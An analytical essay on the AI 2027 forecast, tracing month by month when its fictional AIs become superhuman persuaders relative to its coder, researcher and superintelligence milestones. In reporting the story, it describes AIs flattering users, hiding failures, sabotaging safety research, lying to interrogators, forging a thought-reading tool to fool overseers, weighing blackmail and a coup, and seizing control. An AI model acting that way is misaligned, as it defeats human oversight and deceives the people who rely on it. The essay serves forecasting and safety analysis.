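# Where superhuman persuasion falls in AI 2027's sequence of capability milestones

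## The scenario, its four milestones and what counts as superhuman persuasion

*AI 2027* is a forecast, written as a story, of how artificial intelligence might develop over a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it online on 3 April 2025. The story begins in mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company month by month until its AI systems surpass people at every kind of mental work. Humanity dies out in one of the two endings and survives in the other.

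Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI 2027* that very few people had tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence. They wanted to supply one concrete enough for others to dispute, and they promised prizes for the best rival scenarios. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said they also chose to tell a story because it reaches more readers than an abstract argument does and makes the prospect feel more real to them.

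Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Lifland, a competitive forecaster, wrote a first draft early that year and later worked on the timing forecasts. Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, worked on every part of the story. Dean handled computing power and security, and Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it engaging. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

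Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in August 2021, in a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, praised its accuracy and listed its errors, two of which bear on persuasion. Kokotajlo had expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances, in 2025, but it did so in late 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen. Two errors prove little, but they are a reason to consider AI's persuasive skills separately from their social effects.

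### OpenBrain, the Agents and the fork

AI 2027 calls its fictional leading company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one, and places its competitors three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's strategy is to build AIs that speed up AI research, so that each system helps build the next.

Agent-1, which OpenBrain finishes training in late 2025, is good at many things and best at helping with AI research. Agent-2 follows in January 2027, and OpenBrain keeps training it every day on data that the previous day's version produced. China steals a copy in February, and from then on the fear of losing a race influences most decisions in the story. By March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped produce Agent-3, a better coder than any person. By September, copies of Agent-3 have helped produce Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any person.

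Agent-4 does not have the goals that OpenBrain tried to give it. The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The government responds by putting its own officials alongside the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee. The story forks when the committee has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

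In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 wins the American government's trust, and in 2030 a later system that inherits its goals kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and starts a new series, Safer-1 to Safer-4, beginning with a system whose reasoning people can read in English. Superintelligence still arrives, in April 2028, but under human control.

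The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them at each step. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in charge. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried for a while to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem within two or three months, but couldn't make one realistic. The dates in the race ending are therefore the better guide to what the authors expected.

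### The progress multiplier and the milestones

OpenBrain's lead comes from using AI to improve AI, so AI 2027 tracks the speedup with an AI research and development (R&D) progress multiplier. This is the speed at which a company's algorithms improve with AI help, divided by the speed without it. In early 2026 OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, so it makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without.

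The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the wait for experiments to finish, so it rises far more slowly than the AIs' raw speed. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. The multiplier is only 4 at that point, because coding is one part of research and each extra coder adds less than the one before. It reaches 10 in June and about 50 in September.

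The multiplier also leaves out growth in computing power, which AI 2027 credits with about half of ordinary AI progress. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast. A high multiplier also doesn't mean that the pace will last. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year when humans do the research. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. AI 2027 guesses that this might happen five to ten times, over a few weeks or months, before the field ran into limits that human researchers would have reached years later.

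Four milestones mark the climb. The dates are those of the race ending.

| Milestone | Definition | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Meets the same standard for all cognitive work in AI research | August 2027 |
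| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Is vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

Persuasion is not one of the four milestones, and neither is hacking or the design of biological weapons, though both of those matter to the plot. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain that they chose milestones with a focus on AI research and expected general abilities to improve alongside. The supplement also gives the milestones numerical thresholds and wide error margins. For each milestone, they estimate how long human researchers would need on their own, then shorten that time according to how much the AIs speed up the work. Skill at persuading voters would not make experiments finish sooner, so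 it has no place in this calculation. We therefore can't infer from its absence whether Kokotajlo and Lifland expected superhuman persuasion early or late.

The order of AI 2027's four milestones is a considered forecast, but the timing of persuasion received less scrutiny and is closer to a plausible detail. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast had informed the placing of the milestones relative to one another. Persuasion had no such forecast behind it, as the supplements cover only computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Alexander (2025), in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, recalled that the team had debated whether to include extreme persuasive ability at all and ended up "weakly predicting it's possible". He thought the outcome would change little if it turned out to be impossible. AI 2027 makes a similar admission in its appendix on the subject, which says that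 the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

The year in the title needs a caution too. At publication 2027 was the authors' most likely year, not their median. The two can come apart when a forecast has a long tail: one year may be likelier than any other single year while more than half of the probability lies in all the later years together. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI research done by AIs feeds on itself, slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still his likeliest year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested reading the story as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario. (The team has revised its timelines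 since.)

A general delay could change where superhuman persuasion falls in the sequence. The four milestones build on one another, so they would tend to be delayed together. Persuasion is outside that chain and need not be delayed with them, so the later the superhuman coder arrives, the more time there is for superhuman persuasion to come first.

### Three meanings of superhuman persuasion

Superhuman persuasion means changing people's beliefs or actions more effectively than the best human persuaders can. This definition leaves open which people are persuaded, over how long, and what the persuader can use besides words, so the term is used for at least three different feats.

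The most modest form of superhuman persuasion is to persuade better than humans in a single conversation. An AI talks to someone for a few minutes about a tax, a vaccine or a charity, and researchers measure whether that person's opinion moves further, or whether she gives more money, than after a talk with a human persuader. The AI doesn't need to remember earlier meetings or be able to deliver on a promise. Researchers can test this directly, with random assignment and a control group, but the result depends heavily on who the human persuader is. Out-arguing a volunteer who signed up online is much easier than out-arguing a professional campaigner, and only a win over the best persuaders satisfies the definition.

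A second feat is to beat political operators inside institutions over months, and this is the kind of persuasion *AI 2027* describes. Its appendix, under the heading "Superpersuasion", says that Agent-5 does ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, but much better than the very best humans. Several of the advantages it lists have little to do with eloquence. Agent-5 gives better advice than any other lobbyist, reacts faster to events and predicts their outcomes more accurately. It can also produce arguments and evidence for its own trustworthiness at superhuman speed, and its audience is already inclined to believe them and is also worried about elections, jobs and China.

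An adviser whose advice keeps working earns trust, regardless of how it speaks. Persuasion in this sense therefore includes strategy, forecasting and expert knowledge, which is a reason to expect it later than success in a single conversation. It is also much harder to test, because nobody can randomly assign governments to an AI or a human lobbyist and compare the results a year later.

The third feat is to convince anyone of anything. AI 2027 explicitly does not claim that this is possible, citing uncertainty about whether even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into, for instance, betraying their country. It does not rule it out either. A footnote points to the AI Box experiment, a game associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one player acts as a confined AI and tries to talk the other into letting it out. The second player only has to refuse in order to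 win, yet some who were sure they could not be persuaded have given in. This falls well short of showing that anyone can be convinced of anything, since the player in the AI's role also lost some of the games, and letting out an imaginary AI has little consequence for the loser.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander worried that readers would mistake a claim of the second kind for one of the third and dismiss it. He places persuasion on a scale that runs from an ordinary person through a really good salesman to Steve Jobs, and asks why it should stop there. If charisma had a hard ceiling near the level of the most charismatic people alive, he argues, many gifted people would cluster just below it. Instead he sees a bell curve with a few exceptional people far out at the end, as with sprinters. How far out the best of them lies depends mostly on how many people there are, so he thinks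 it would be a strange coincidence if the human record were also the limit of what is possible.

The argument gives a fair reason to expect some room above the best humans, but it doesn't show how much. Alexander assumes the bell curve without measuring it. The comparison with sprinting is also weak in one respect, because a runner's speed depends on the runner, whereas persuasion also depends on the listener, who may be stubborn, distracted or already committed. Past a certain level, extra skill might have very little effect on such people.

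When superhuman persuasion arrives depends on which feat one means. An AI could outdo professional persuaders in short conversations before any system met the definition of a superhuman coder, outmanoeuvre lobbyists only once it was broadly superhuman, and never gain the ability to convince anyone of anything. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that superhuman persuasion would come well before superhuman general intelligence. His prediction and *AI 2027* could both be right if he meant conversations and the scenario refers to institutional politics.

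## Where persuasion appears in the story, month by month

About two dozen passages in *AI 2027* touch on persuasion, flattery, influence or politics, but some are better evidence of timing than others. Hypotheticals, such as an official wondering what an AI could do with propaganda, give no evidence of when an AI gains the ability. Evaluation results, such as test scores, show that an AI had some persuasive skill by then, but not that it had more than a person. Depicted conduct, in which an AI sets out to influence someone and succeeds, is better evidence if a human would have found the task hard. In a few places *AI 2027* states directly how good an AI is, and these statements of ability need the least interpretation.

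When an AI in the story persuades someone, that shows only that it had the skill by then. It could have had the skill earlier without the story showing it, if it had no reason or opportunity to persuade anyone.

| Date | AI | What happens | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | Agent-3 | Flatters users and hides its failures better than earlier models did | Depicted conduct |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | Advises OpenBrain on strategy, but not at a superhuman level | Statement of ability |
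| July 2027 | Agent-3-mini and others | One American in ten calls an AI a close friend | Depicted conduct |
| August 2027 | None in particular | Officials ask whether AI propaganda could beat intelligence agencies | Hypothetical |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | A newspaper cites tests of its persuasion abilities | Evaluation result |
| November 2027 (race) | Agent-5 | Surpasses any group of humans at corporate politics and wins over the Oversight Committee | Statement of ability, depicted conduct |
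| December 2027 (race) | Agent-5 | Advises senior officials and steers them | Depicted conduct |
| February 2028 (slowdown) | Safer-3 | Could surpass the CIA at mass influence, given a state's resources | Evaluation result, with a condition |
| April 2028 (slowdown) | Safer-4 | Is much better than Bismarck at politics | Statement of ability |
| June 2028 (slowdown) | DeepCent's AIs | Are superhuman at everything, including persuasion | Statement of ability |

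### Flattery, advice and friendship before the fork

Flattery appears as early as late 2025, when Agent-1 often tells OpenBrain's researchers what they want to hear. By April 2027, Agent-3 is much better at it. Agent-3 tells users white lies, covers up its failures and uses the same statistical tricks as human scientists to make dull results look exciting. Before OpenBrain trains it to be honest, it sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer as the training goes on, but the safety team can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

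If a user asks about politics, Agent-3 gives the median view of news sources and educated elites, unless it knows that the user thinks otherwise, in which case it agrees with the user. This is close to the opposite of persuasion, because Agent-3 adopts the user's view instead of trying to change it. Covering up a failure does take some persuasive skill, since it changes what a supervisor believes, but AI 2027 compares Agent-3 with earlier models, not with the best human liars.

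In April, OpenBrain's safety team builds probes, which are detectors that read an AI's internal activity, and trains them to catch bad behaviour. One of the training examples is an AI trying to persuade humans to give it more power. Seven months later, in the race ending, Agent-5 does this without being caught.

In June, Agent-3's work moves closer to politics as it begins to advise OpenBrain on how to divide its resources and handle the government. People are sceptical about deferring to it at first, then come round as its short-term decisions turn out well. Its habit of flattery makes it less useful where its advice is hard to check, and AI 2027 adds that it is "not yet superhuman". Agent-3 has been a superhuman coder since March, so this must refer to its strategic judgement. The remark is the clearest upper limit AI 2027 places on any skill related to persuasion before the fork. Agent-3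 gains influence because its advice works, well before it can outmanoeuvre anyone.

In July, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3, to the public. By then 10% of Americans, most of them young, consider an AI a close friend. These friendships give AIs influence, but nobody in the story uses them to change a belief or a vote. Affection for AIs also doesn't seem to carry over to OpenBrain. In July only 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove, a net rating of −35%, which slips towards −40% in August.

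In August, defence officials ask whether an AI could run propaganda campaigns better than those of intelligence agencies. They also ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence or go rogue, and these questions are all hypothetical. The President, who is used to people flattering him and then betraying him, wonders whether the AIs are doing the same. Humans are still doing the persuading at this point, since OpenBrain's staff are the ones who reassure him.

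Officials had learned about AI hacking much sooner and in more concrete terms. In February they learned that Agent-2 was only a little worse than the best human hackers and could run in thousands of copies. Persuasion was still speculative half a year after hacking had become a military asset. That order fits Alexander's view in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that hacking is one of the first AI skills to matter in geopolitics.

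### The leaked evaluation of Agent-4

AI 2027 first hints at an AI with exceptional persuasive skill in October 2027, when a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The newspaper reports that tests of Agent-4 found "off-the-charts bioweapons capabilities, persuasion abilities" and enough skill to take over most office work, along with warning signs about its goals. AI 2027 dates the superhuman AI researcher to August 2027 in its list of milestones but gives Agent-4 its own chapter in September, so the hint comes one or two months after that milestone.

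"Off-the-charts" is only a faint hint of superhuman persuasion. It may describe only the bioweapons, since it makes little sense when applied to the later items in the list. Even if it covers persuasion, the chart could be based on earlier models or average people, whereas superhuman persuasion requires beating the best human persuaders. AI 2027 never describes the tests, so a reader can't tell whether Agent-4 had to change a stranger's mind in ten minutes or win a month-long struggle inside a company.

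October might have gone better for Agent-4 if it had already been a superhuman persuader. The leak sets off a furious public reaction. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The Oversight Committee then votes 6–4 on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, one changed vote would have produced a tie.

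Neither the backlash nor the vote is much evidence of how persuasive Agent-4 is, though. The public had never heard of Agent-4 before the leak and had no way to talk to it. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots, which had been trying for years to turn Americans against AI, add to the backlash, but their audience was already suspicious. All the arguments to the committee that AI 2027 describes come from humans. Worried researchers make the case for stopping, and less worried researchers and executives reply. Agent-4 isn't shown lobbying anyone. It also has good reason to keep quiet, because an AI suspected of deceiving its overseers would look guiltier if it campaigned to stay switched on. The narrow margin suits the plot as well, since AI 2027 has two endings that both need to follow plausibly from the same committee.

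Agent-4's answers under questioning are stronger evidence against it. In the race ending, when people ask it to explain its research, it pretends the work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations. Weaker AIs flag some of its lies, and the alignment team, which is responsible for giving the AI the right goals, becomes more suspicious. Agent-4 survives because OpenBrain's leaders ignore the team's memos, having already convinced themselves that a few quick fixes dealt with the risk.

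The slowdown ending contains a harder test of Agent-4's persuasion. OpenBrain's researchers isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and ask each the same questions about past research. The copies can't communicate, but they all give the same excuse, that the techniques are too complicated for people to understand. The researchers, who are experts in those techniques, keep asking for details until the copies contradict one another. A lie detector trained on Agent-4's earlier lies helps the researchers work out what it has been hiding, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

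A brilliant persuader might have failed this test too. Interrogators question accomplices separately because even charming people who have agreed on a story tend to contradict each other on the details. Still, neither ending of AI 2027 shows Agent-4 winning over anyone who doubts it.

AI 2027 never shows superhuman persuasion at this stage, though the text is compatible with it. A note attached to the October chapter says that the scenario now involves guessing at the strategy of AIs "more capable than the best humans in most domains", and persuasion could be one of those domains. But a footnote from the month before calls Agent-4 only somewhat superhuman, and most of all in coding and AI research.

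### Agent-5 wins over the committee, then the government

The race ending shows superhuman persuasion a month later, in the November 2027 chapter, "Superhuman Politicking". AI 2027 says there that Agent-5 is better at internal corporate politics "than any group of humans, and it's not even close", and attributes this to its ability to learn, its general intelligence and the company messages and emails it has read. This is the story's earliest explicit statement that an AI surpasses people at a form of persuasion.

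Agent-5 uses its skill at persuasion to gain more freedom. It knows what evidence would lead the Oversight Committee to call a halt and makes sure none appears, while quickly supplying polished evidence that will earn the committee's trust. In an example from a footnote, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless, so anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

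Copies of Agent-5 then build prototypes of what it could do with more autonomy. It could run power plants more efficiently, develop lucrative products, lobby the government on OpenBrain's behalf and carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee is jubilant and gives Agent-5 more autonomy in all these areas. The committee keeps the monitoring system as a safeguard, but Agent-5 designed much of that system and is trying to sabotage it.

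AI 2027 concedes that this "isn't a particularly difficult" persuasion task. The committee had already decided that things were probably fine, nothing bad had happened since, and China was only a few months behind. A capable human executive with the same forged evidence might well have succeeded, so the episode alone doesn't prove superhuman skill. The date rests on AI 2027's statement about corporate politics.

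The forged tool also helps explain why the skill appears at this point. By November, Agent-5 has reached the superintelligent AI researcher milestone, and the committee has to judge whether Agent-5's thoughts are safe. That is a question about AI research, the subject on which Agent-5 is furthest ahead of everyone in the room. It can produce technical evidence that no human can check, which would give any persuader, eloquent or not, a huge advantage. Agent-5 might have had a harder time if the committee had been deciding something its members understood as well as it did.

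At this stage Agent-5 has little influence outside OpenBrain. In November most Americans want their government to negotiate with China, which is offering large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders, not Agent-5, talk the President out of a deal by asking why America should stop when it is winning.

In December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5, which appears on video calls as a charismatic avatar. AI 2027 describes it as a far more engaging conversation partner than any human, and almost everyone with access spends hours a day with it. This is the first time AI 2027 places an AI above people in ordinary conversation, though being more engaging doesn't necessarily make it better at changing people's minds.

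Much of Agent-5's influence over officials comes from its usefulness. They have never had such a good employee, and losing it would feel like losing their laptop and their best friend. Some people refuse to use it. Their colleagues call them luddites or dinosaurs, and rivals who use Agent-5 outperform them. Competition gradually removes these holdouts from positions where they could get in Agent-5's way, so it doesn't have to persuade them.

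With the remaining officials, Agent-5 works in small steps. Its advice plays down arguments for actions that would go against its interests. It brokers favours, for instance by mentioning that a senator might support an official's plans in exchange for help with hers. It may also use blackmail, but only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. AI 2027 says Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup already, but humans could probably still switch it off, so politics is the safer route. AI 2027 estimates that it would need a few months to become a trusted adviser to most senior officials, which puts the full effect of its persuasion in early 2028.

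The hardest feats of persuasion come later in 2028, after the scenario's date for artificial superintelligence, when Agent-5 is far beyond human geniuses in every field. Safety advocates who have spent years warning about AI often mellow after long conversations with it. Agent-5 also convinces the American military that China's AIs are helping to build terrifying new weapons, and that it should respond with weapons Agent-5 will design. Senior officers set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the decision to use force. Persuading them is more impressive than persuading the committee because they had professional reasons to resist.

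### How much persuasion the plot needs

In the "Superpersuasion" box accompanying the December chapter, AI 2027 claims that its story underestimates superhuman persuasion because the plot hardly uses it, and so a typical corporate lobbyist's skill would be enough. That is a strong claim about a story with a chapter called "Superhuman Politicking", so it is worth checking against the events.

The claim holds up well for the Oversight Committee. Most members want to continue, China is close behind, and the forged tool accounts for much of the persuasion. A lobbyist with the same tool and audience would have a good chance of persuading them. The claim also holds for December, when officials rely on Agent-5 because it gives them better advice than anyone else can. The plot would be the same if the suspicious safety advocates stayed unconvinced, because hardly anyone is listening to them by then.

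The claim is weaker where Agent-5 has to avoid mistakes. It must repeatedly judge which evidence would alarm the committee and which officials it can safely blackmail. An ordinary lobbyist gets such things wrong fairly often, and a single exposed threat might have led the humans to shut Agent-5 down. An advocate with average charm also seems likely to struggle to change the military's mind, although officers who see a rival arming itself might agree if the advocate could deliver the weapons.

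On the whole, AI 2027 is right that the takeover depends more on usefulness, forged evidence and a receptive audience than on extraordinary charm. This affects how much the November date can tell us. The takeover didn't require superhuman persuasion to arrive early, so the plot didn't distort the date. But the date could also be wrong by several months without damaging the story, so there was little reason to work it out carefully.

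### Influence under human control in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the AIs with political talent work for people, some of whom are tempted to seize power. A note to the November 2027 chapter describes how someone who controls a superintelligence might do this by political means. The AI could advise on alliances and campaigns and win slightly better terms in every deal. It could also give the person's rivals advice that looked helpful but was secretly harmful. The result might be a superficial democracy, in which AIs either fake the elections or sway public opinion so well that they don't have to. All of this is hypothetical, and AI 2027 gives no date for it.

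A more definite claim comes in February 2028 with Safer-3, which is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Preliminary tests find that it has terrifying capabilities. AI 2027 says that with a state's resources, Safer-3 could easily surpass organisations such as the CIA at mass influence campaigns, and that its campaigns would be cheaper and harder to trace. Nobody in the story gives it those resources or runs such a campaign. The task also differs from Agent-5's, because Safer-3 would have to reach and steer millions of strangers, whereas Agent-5 had a handful of committee members to study.

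Safer-3 is also superhuman at giving advice, where Agent-3 fell short in June 2027. OpenBrain's chief executive checks most of his decisions with it, and the President consults it on foreign policy. Its copies prepare full reports on the hundred questions they predict a leader is most likely to ask. When the Americans ask how to deal with China, Safer-3 sets out several strategies and the President picks the most aggressive. AI 2027 doesn't suggest that Safer-3 pushed him towards any of them.

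By March, Safer-3 could be the world's greatest campaign adviser, but the Oversight Committee's members support different candidates and can read one another's exchanges with it. After some argument, they give both major parties the same access, so the election that follows can't show how many votes such an adviser can win.

Superintelligence arrives in April with Safer-4, which AI 2027 describes as much better than Einstein at physics and "much better than Bismarck at politics". Otto von Bismarck, the nineteenth-century Prussian statesman who unified Germany, owed his reputation to alliances and well-timed wars as much as to persuading people. The comparison therefore covers political skill in a broad sense, as it does when AI 2027 describes Agent-5.

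The only order to sway the public comes from humans. In May, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 with instructions to improve public sentiment around AI. According to a footnote, the public doesn't know about these instructions. OpenBrain's net approval was about −20% in March, and by July Americans feel optimistic about AI for the first time in years. The Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, leads by five points in September and wins the election. But the government has also released more information and made peace with China, and both parties have promised a basic income to people who lose their jobs. Any of these could have improved the mood without the chatbot, and AI 2027 doesn't specify how much the secret instructions contributed.

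AI 2027 is most explicit about persuasion in its account of June 2028, where the AIs of DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, are now "superhuman at everything, including persuasion". Chinese leaders were wary of them at first, but the AIs have since proved useful and produced a great deal of convincing evidence that they deserve trust, much as Agent-5 did in the other ending.

In the same month, an attempt at persuasion fails at a summit. Safer-4 advises some of the American delegates through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates carry laptops connected to their own AI, DeepCent-2. Safer-4 suspects, correctly, that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to share China's goals. The Americans offer to prove it if they can examine the system. The Chinese fear a trick and refuse, but they agree to run tests that Safer-4 has designed. Older Chinese models carry out the tests and report no problems. The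 Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, and the talks make no progress.

The Americans, then, can't convince the Chinese of something true and vitally important to China, even with an adviser far better than Bismarck. China's leaders have an equally able adviser with the opposite interest, and they have no independent way to check either one. Agent-5 faced no such opponent in November 2027, and it succeeded with the Oversight Committee partly because the only AIs that could have exposed it were on its side or much weaker.

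AI 2027's boldest ideas about persuasion concern the years after 2028. Some people want to ask Safer-∞, the continually improving successor to Safer-4, to guide humanity through its big decisions. Others object that it could persuade everyone of its own vision so easily that humans would no longer be deciding anything. In an appendix, AI 2027 considers a committee that stays in power by having Safer-∞ bring public opinion into line with the committee's wishes every time. This comes close to a mass version of convincing anyone of anything, but AI 2027 raises it only as a possibility. The story itself shows only a government whose AI is good enough at public relations to smooth over much of the dissent.

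### Where the skill falls among the milestones

In AI 2027, Agent-3 is not yet superhuman as a strategic adviser in June 2027, and in November Agent-5 beats any group of humans at corporate politics. Superhuman persuasion in the institutional sense therefore arrives between those months, after the superhuman coder of March. The superhuman AI researcher also arrives in this period, but the only sign of persuasive skill at that stage is a newspaper's mention of tests. AI 2027 first depicts superhuman persuasion at the same time as the superintelligent AI researcher, about a month before artificial superintelligence.

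The slowdown ending has a similar order with a slightly longer gap. Safer-3 could outdo the CIA at mass influence in February 2028, and Safer-4 reaches superintelligence in April. The match isn't exact, because AI 2027 doesn't assign Safer-3 to one of its milestones and mass influence is a different task from office politics. Still, the order suggests that AI 2027 doesn't treat superhuman influence as requiring full superintelligence.

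A lead of one or two months is too small to support a strong conclusion. Each 2027 chapter covers a month, so the story can't show a shorter interval, and in the race ending the same AI, Agent-5, reaches both milestones. AI 2027 also says that progress over 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than it describes, which would make the month between Agent-5's politicking and superintelligence as long as about five months or as short as about six days.

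These dates also apply only to politics inside institutions and to mass influence campaigns. AI 2027 gives no date for persuading a stranger in a single conversation. It first compares an AI with people as a conversation partner in December 2027, and that comparison is about how engaging the AI is. The story is consistent with Agent-3-mini, or even Agent-1, already being able to change a stranger's mind in ten minutes more reliably than a professional campaigner.

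## What the milestone definitions imply about persuasion

AI 2027 first shows clearly superhuman persuasion in November 2027, but its definitions of the four milestones would allow almost any date before artificial superintelligence (ASI). The first three milestones measure only AI research, so an AI could reach all of them and still be very bad at persuading people. ASI covers every cognitive task, so it is the only milestone that requires superhuman persuasion.

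### Why persuasion can't come after ASI

*AI 2027* defines its milestones briefly, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give most of the requirements in their takeoff forecast. A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and those agents finish coding tasks 30 times as fast, on average, as its best coder would. The tasks include building experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first. The agents must also match other top coders with different specialities.

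A superhuman AI researcher meets the same requirements for number, speed and range in everything the best human AI researcher does. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the superhuman one by twice the gap between the superhuman one and an AI that matches the company's median researcher. ASI must be twice as far above the best human professional as that professional is above the median one, at every cognitive task. These professionals are drawn from the whole field, not just the staff of a single company.

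Kokotajlo and Lifland conclude from these definitions that the superhuman coder can't come after the superhuman AI researcher, because coding is part of AI research. The two could arrive together if coding were the last research skill AIs acquired.

ASI is AI that far surpasses every human at every cognitive task. If persuasion is a cognitive task, superhuman persuasion must therefore come before ASI or at the same time.

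The definitions of the other three milestones don't require superhuman persuasion, so it could come before the superhuman coder, after the superintelligent AI researcher or anywhere in between. AI research involves a little persuasion, since a scientist has to convince her colleagues that her experiment deserves the computing power. But an AI could match the best researcher at that and still be far worse at persuasion than the best lobbyist.

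The argument about ASI depends on what counts as a cognitive task, a term that Kokotajlo and Lifland don't define. Writing a persuasive letter or planning a campaign surely counts, but attending a funeral doesn't obviously count, and a politician may owe much of her influence to appearances like that. An AI could be better at every cognitive part of lobbying and still have less influence over a senator than someone the senator has known for twenty years.

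The definition also requires less than it may seem to, because it compares the AI with people. No professional can convince every person of every claim, so an AI could meet the definition without being able to do that.

### How far above the best persuader ASI has to be

Superhuman persuasion begins just above the best human, whereas ASI begins much higher. Suppose the median professional persuader scores 2 on some scale and the best scores 3. An AI that scores 3.1 would already be a superhuman persuader, but the score it needs for ASI depends on how one reads "twice as far above".

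Read literally, the definition concerns ratios. The best persuader's score of 3 is 1.5 times the median. Twice 1.5 is 3, so the AI must be three times as good as the best persuader, which requires a score of 9 (3 × 2 × 1.5). On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, doubling the gap means applying the ratio of 1.5 twice, so the AI needs only 6.75 (3 × 1.5²).

The logarithmic reading is probably the intended one. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the superintelligent AI researcher's lead is twice as large "in log space", a measure they say better fits the spread of researchers' abilities. Their calculations use this reading too. They asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there. They estimated from the answers that better judgement about experiments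 would account for a speedup of 3.25 times, then squared this figure to get a roughly tenfold speedup between the two research milestones. However, they don't repeat the logarithmic wording for ASI, and they have no comparable survey of persuaders.

On either reading, an AI could score anywhere in a wide range and be a superhuman persuader but not persuasive enough to count as ASI. An AI that improved gradually would spend some time in that range, so superhuman persuasion would come before ASI even if persuasion were the last skill to reach ASI's standard. The two would arrive together only if a new system skipped the whole range, which is possible when one generation of AI designs the next.

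This arithmetic fails on a scale with a maximum, such as the share of listeners who change their minds. If the median professional persuades 40% of listeners and the best persuades 60%, the ratio is still 1.5, but ASI would have to persuade 135% of listeners on the logarithmic reading, or 180% on the literal one.

Using odds avoids the problem. The median persuader's odds of success are 2 to 3, and the best persuader's are 2.25 times as high, at 3 to 2. Applying that ratio twice more gives odds of about 7.6 to 1, or 88% of listeners, and the literal reading gives 87%. The same results can therefore make ASI's threshold impossible to meet or put it just under 90% of listeners, depending on how they are expressed.

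If ASI had to be far better than the best human at every task, it could never exist, because some tasks leave no room for improvement. Many adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example. A sensible reading of the definition has to exempt such tasks. But persuasion might be exempt too if the best human persuaders are already close to the limit of what listeners will accept. An AI could then count as ASI without being much better at persuasion than they are.

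Alexander's comparison of persuaders with sprinters is a reason to doubt that the best humans are so close to the limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly argue that the best scientists so far are unlikely to mark the upper limit of research ability. Their survey suggests that the best researchers are well ahead of the median, but their forecast has no figures for persuasion.

### Ninety-five years of research in two months

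If superhuman persuasion comes before ASI, the forecast doesn't establish how long before, because it gives no date for persuasion. It does estimate the time between the superintelligent AI researcher and ASI. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long human researchers would take to get from one to the other without AI help or extra computing power. Their median is 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years.

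AI 2027 measures the remaining distance to superintelligence in jumps, where one jump is the gap between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher. Beating a whole field by the required margin, rather than one company's staff, takes a bit less than one jump. Extending that lead from AI research to every other cognitive task takes about half a jump. The total is 1.25 jumps, which AI 2027 raises to 1.5 to allow for changing returns to research. By this estimate, less than half of the remaining distance involves skills outside AI research.

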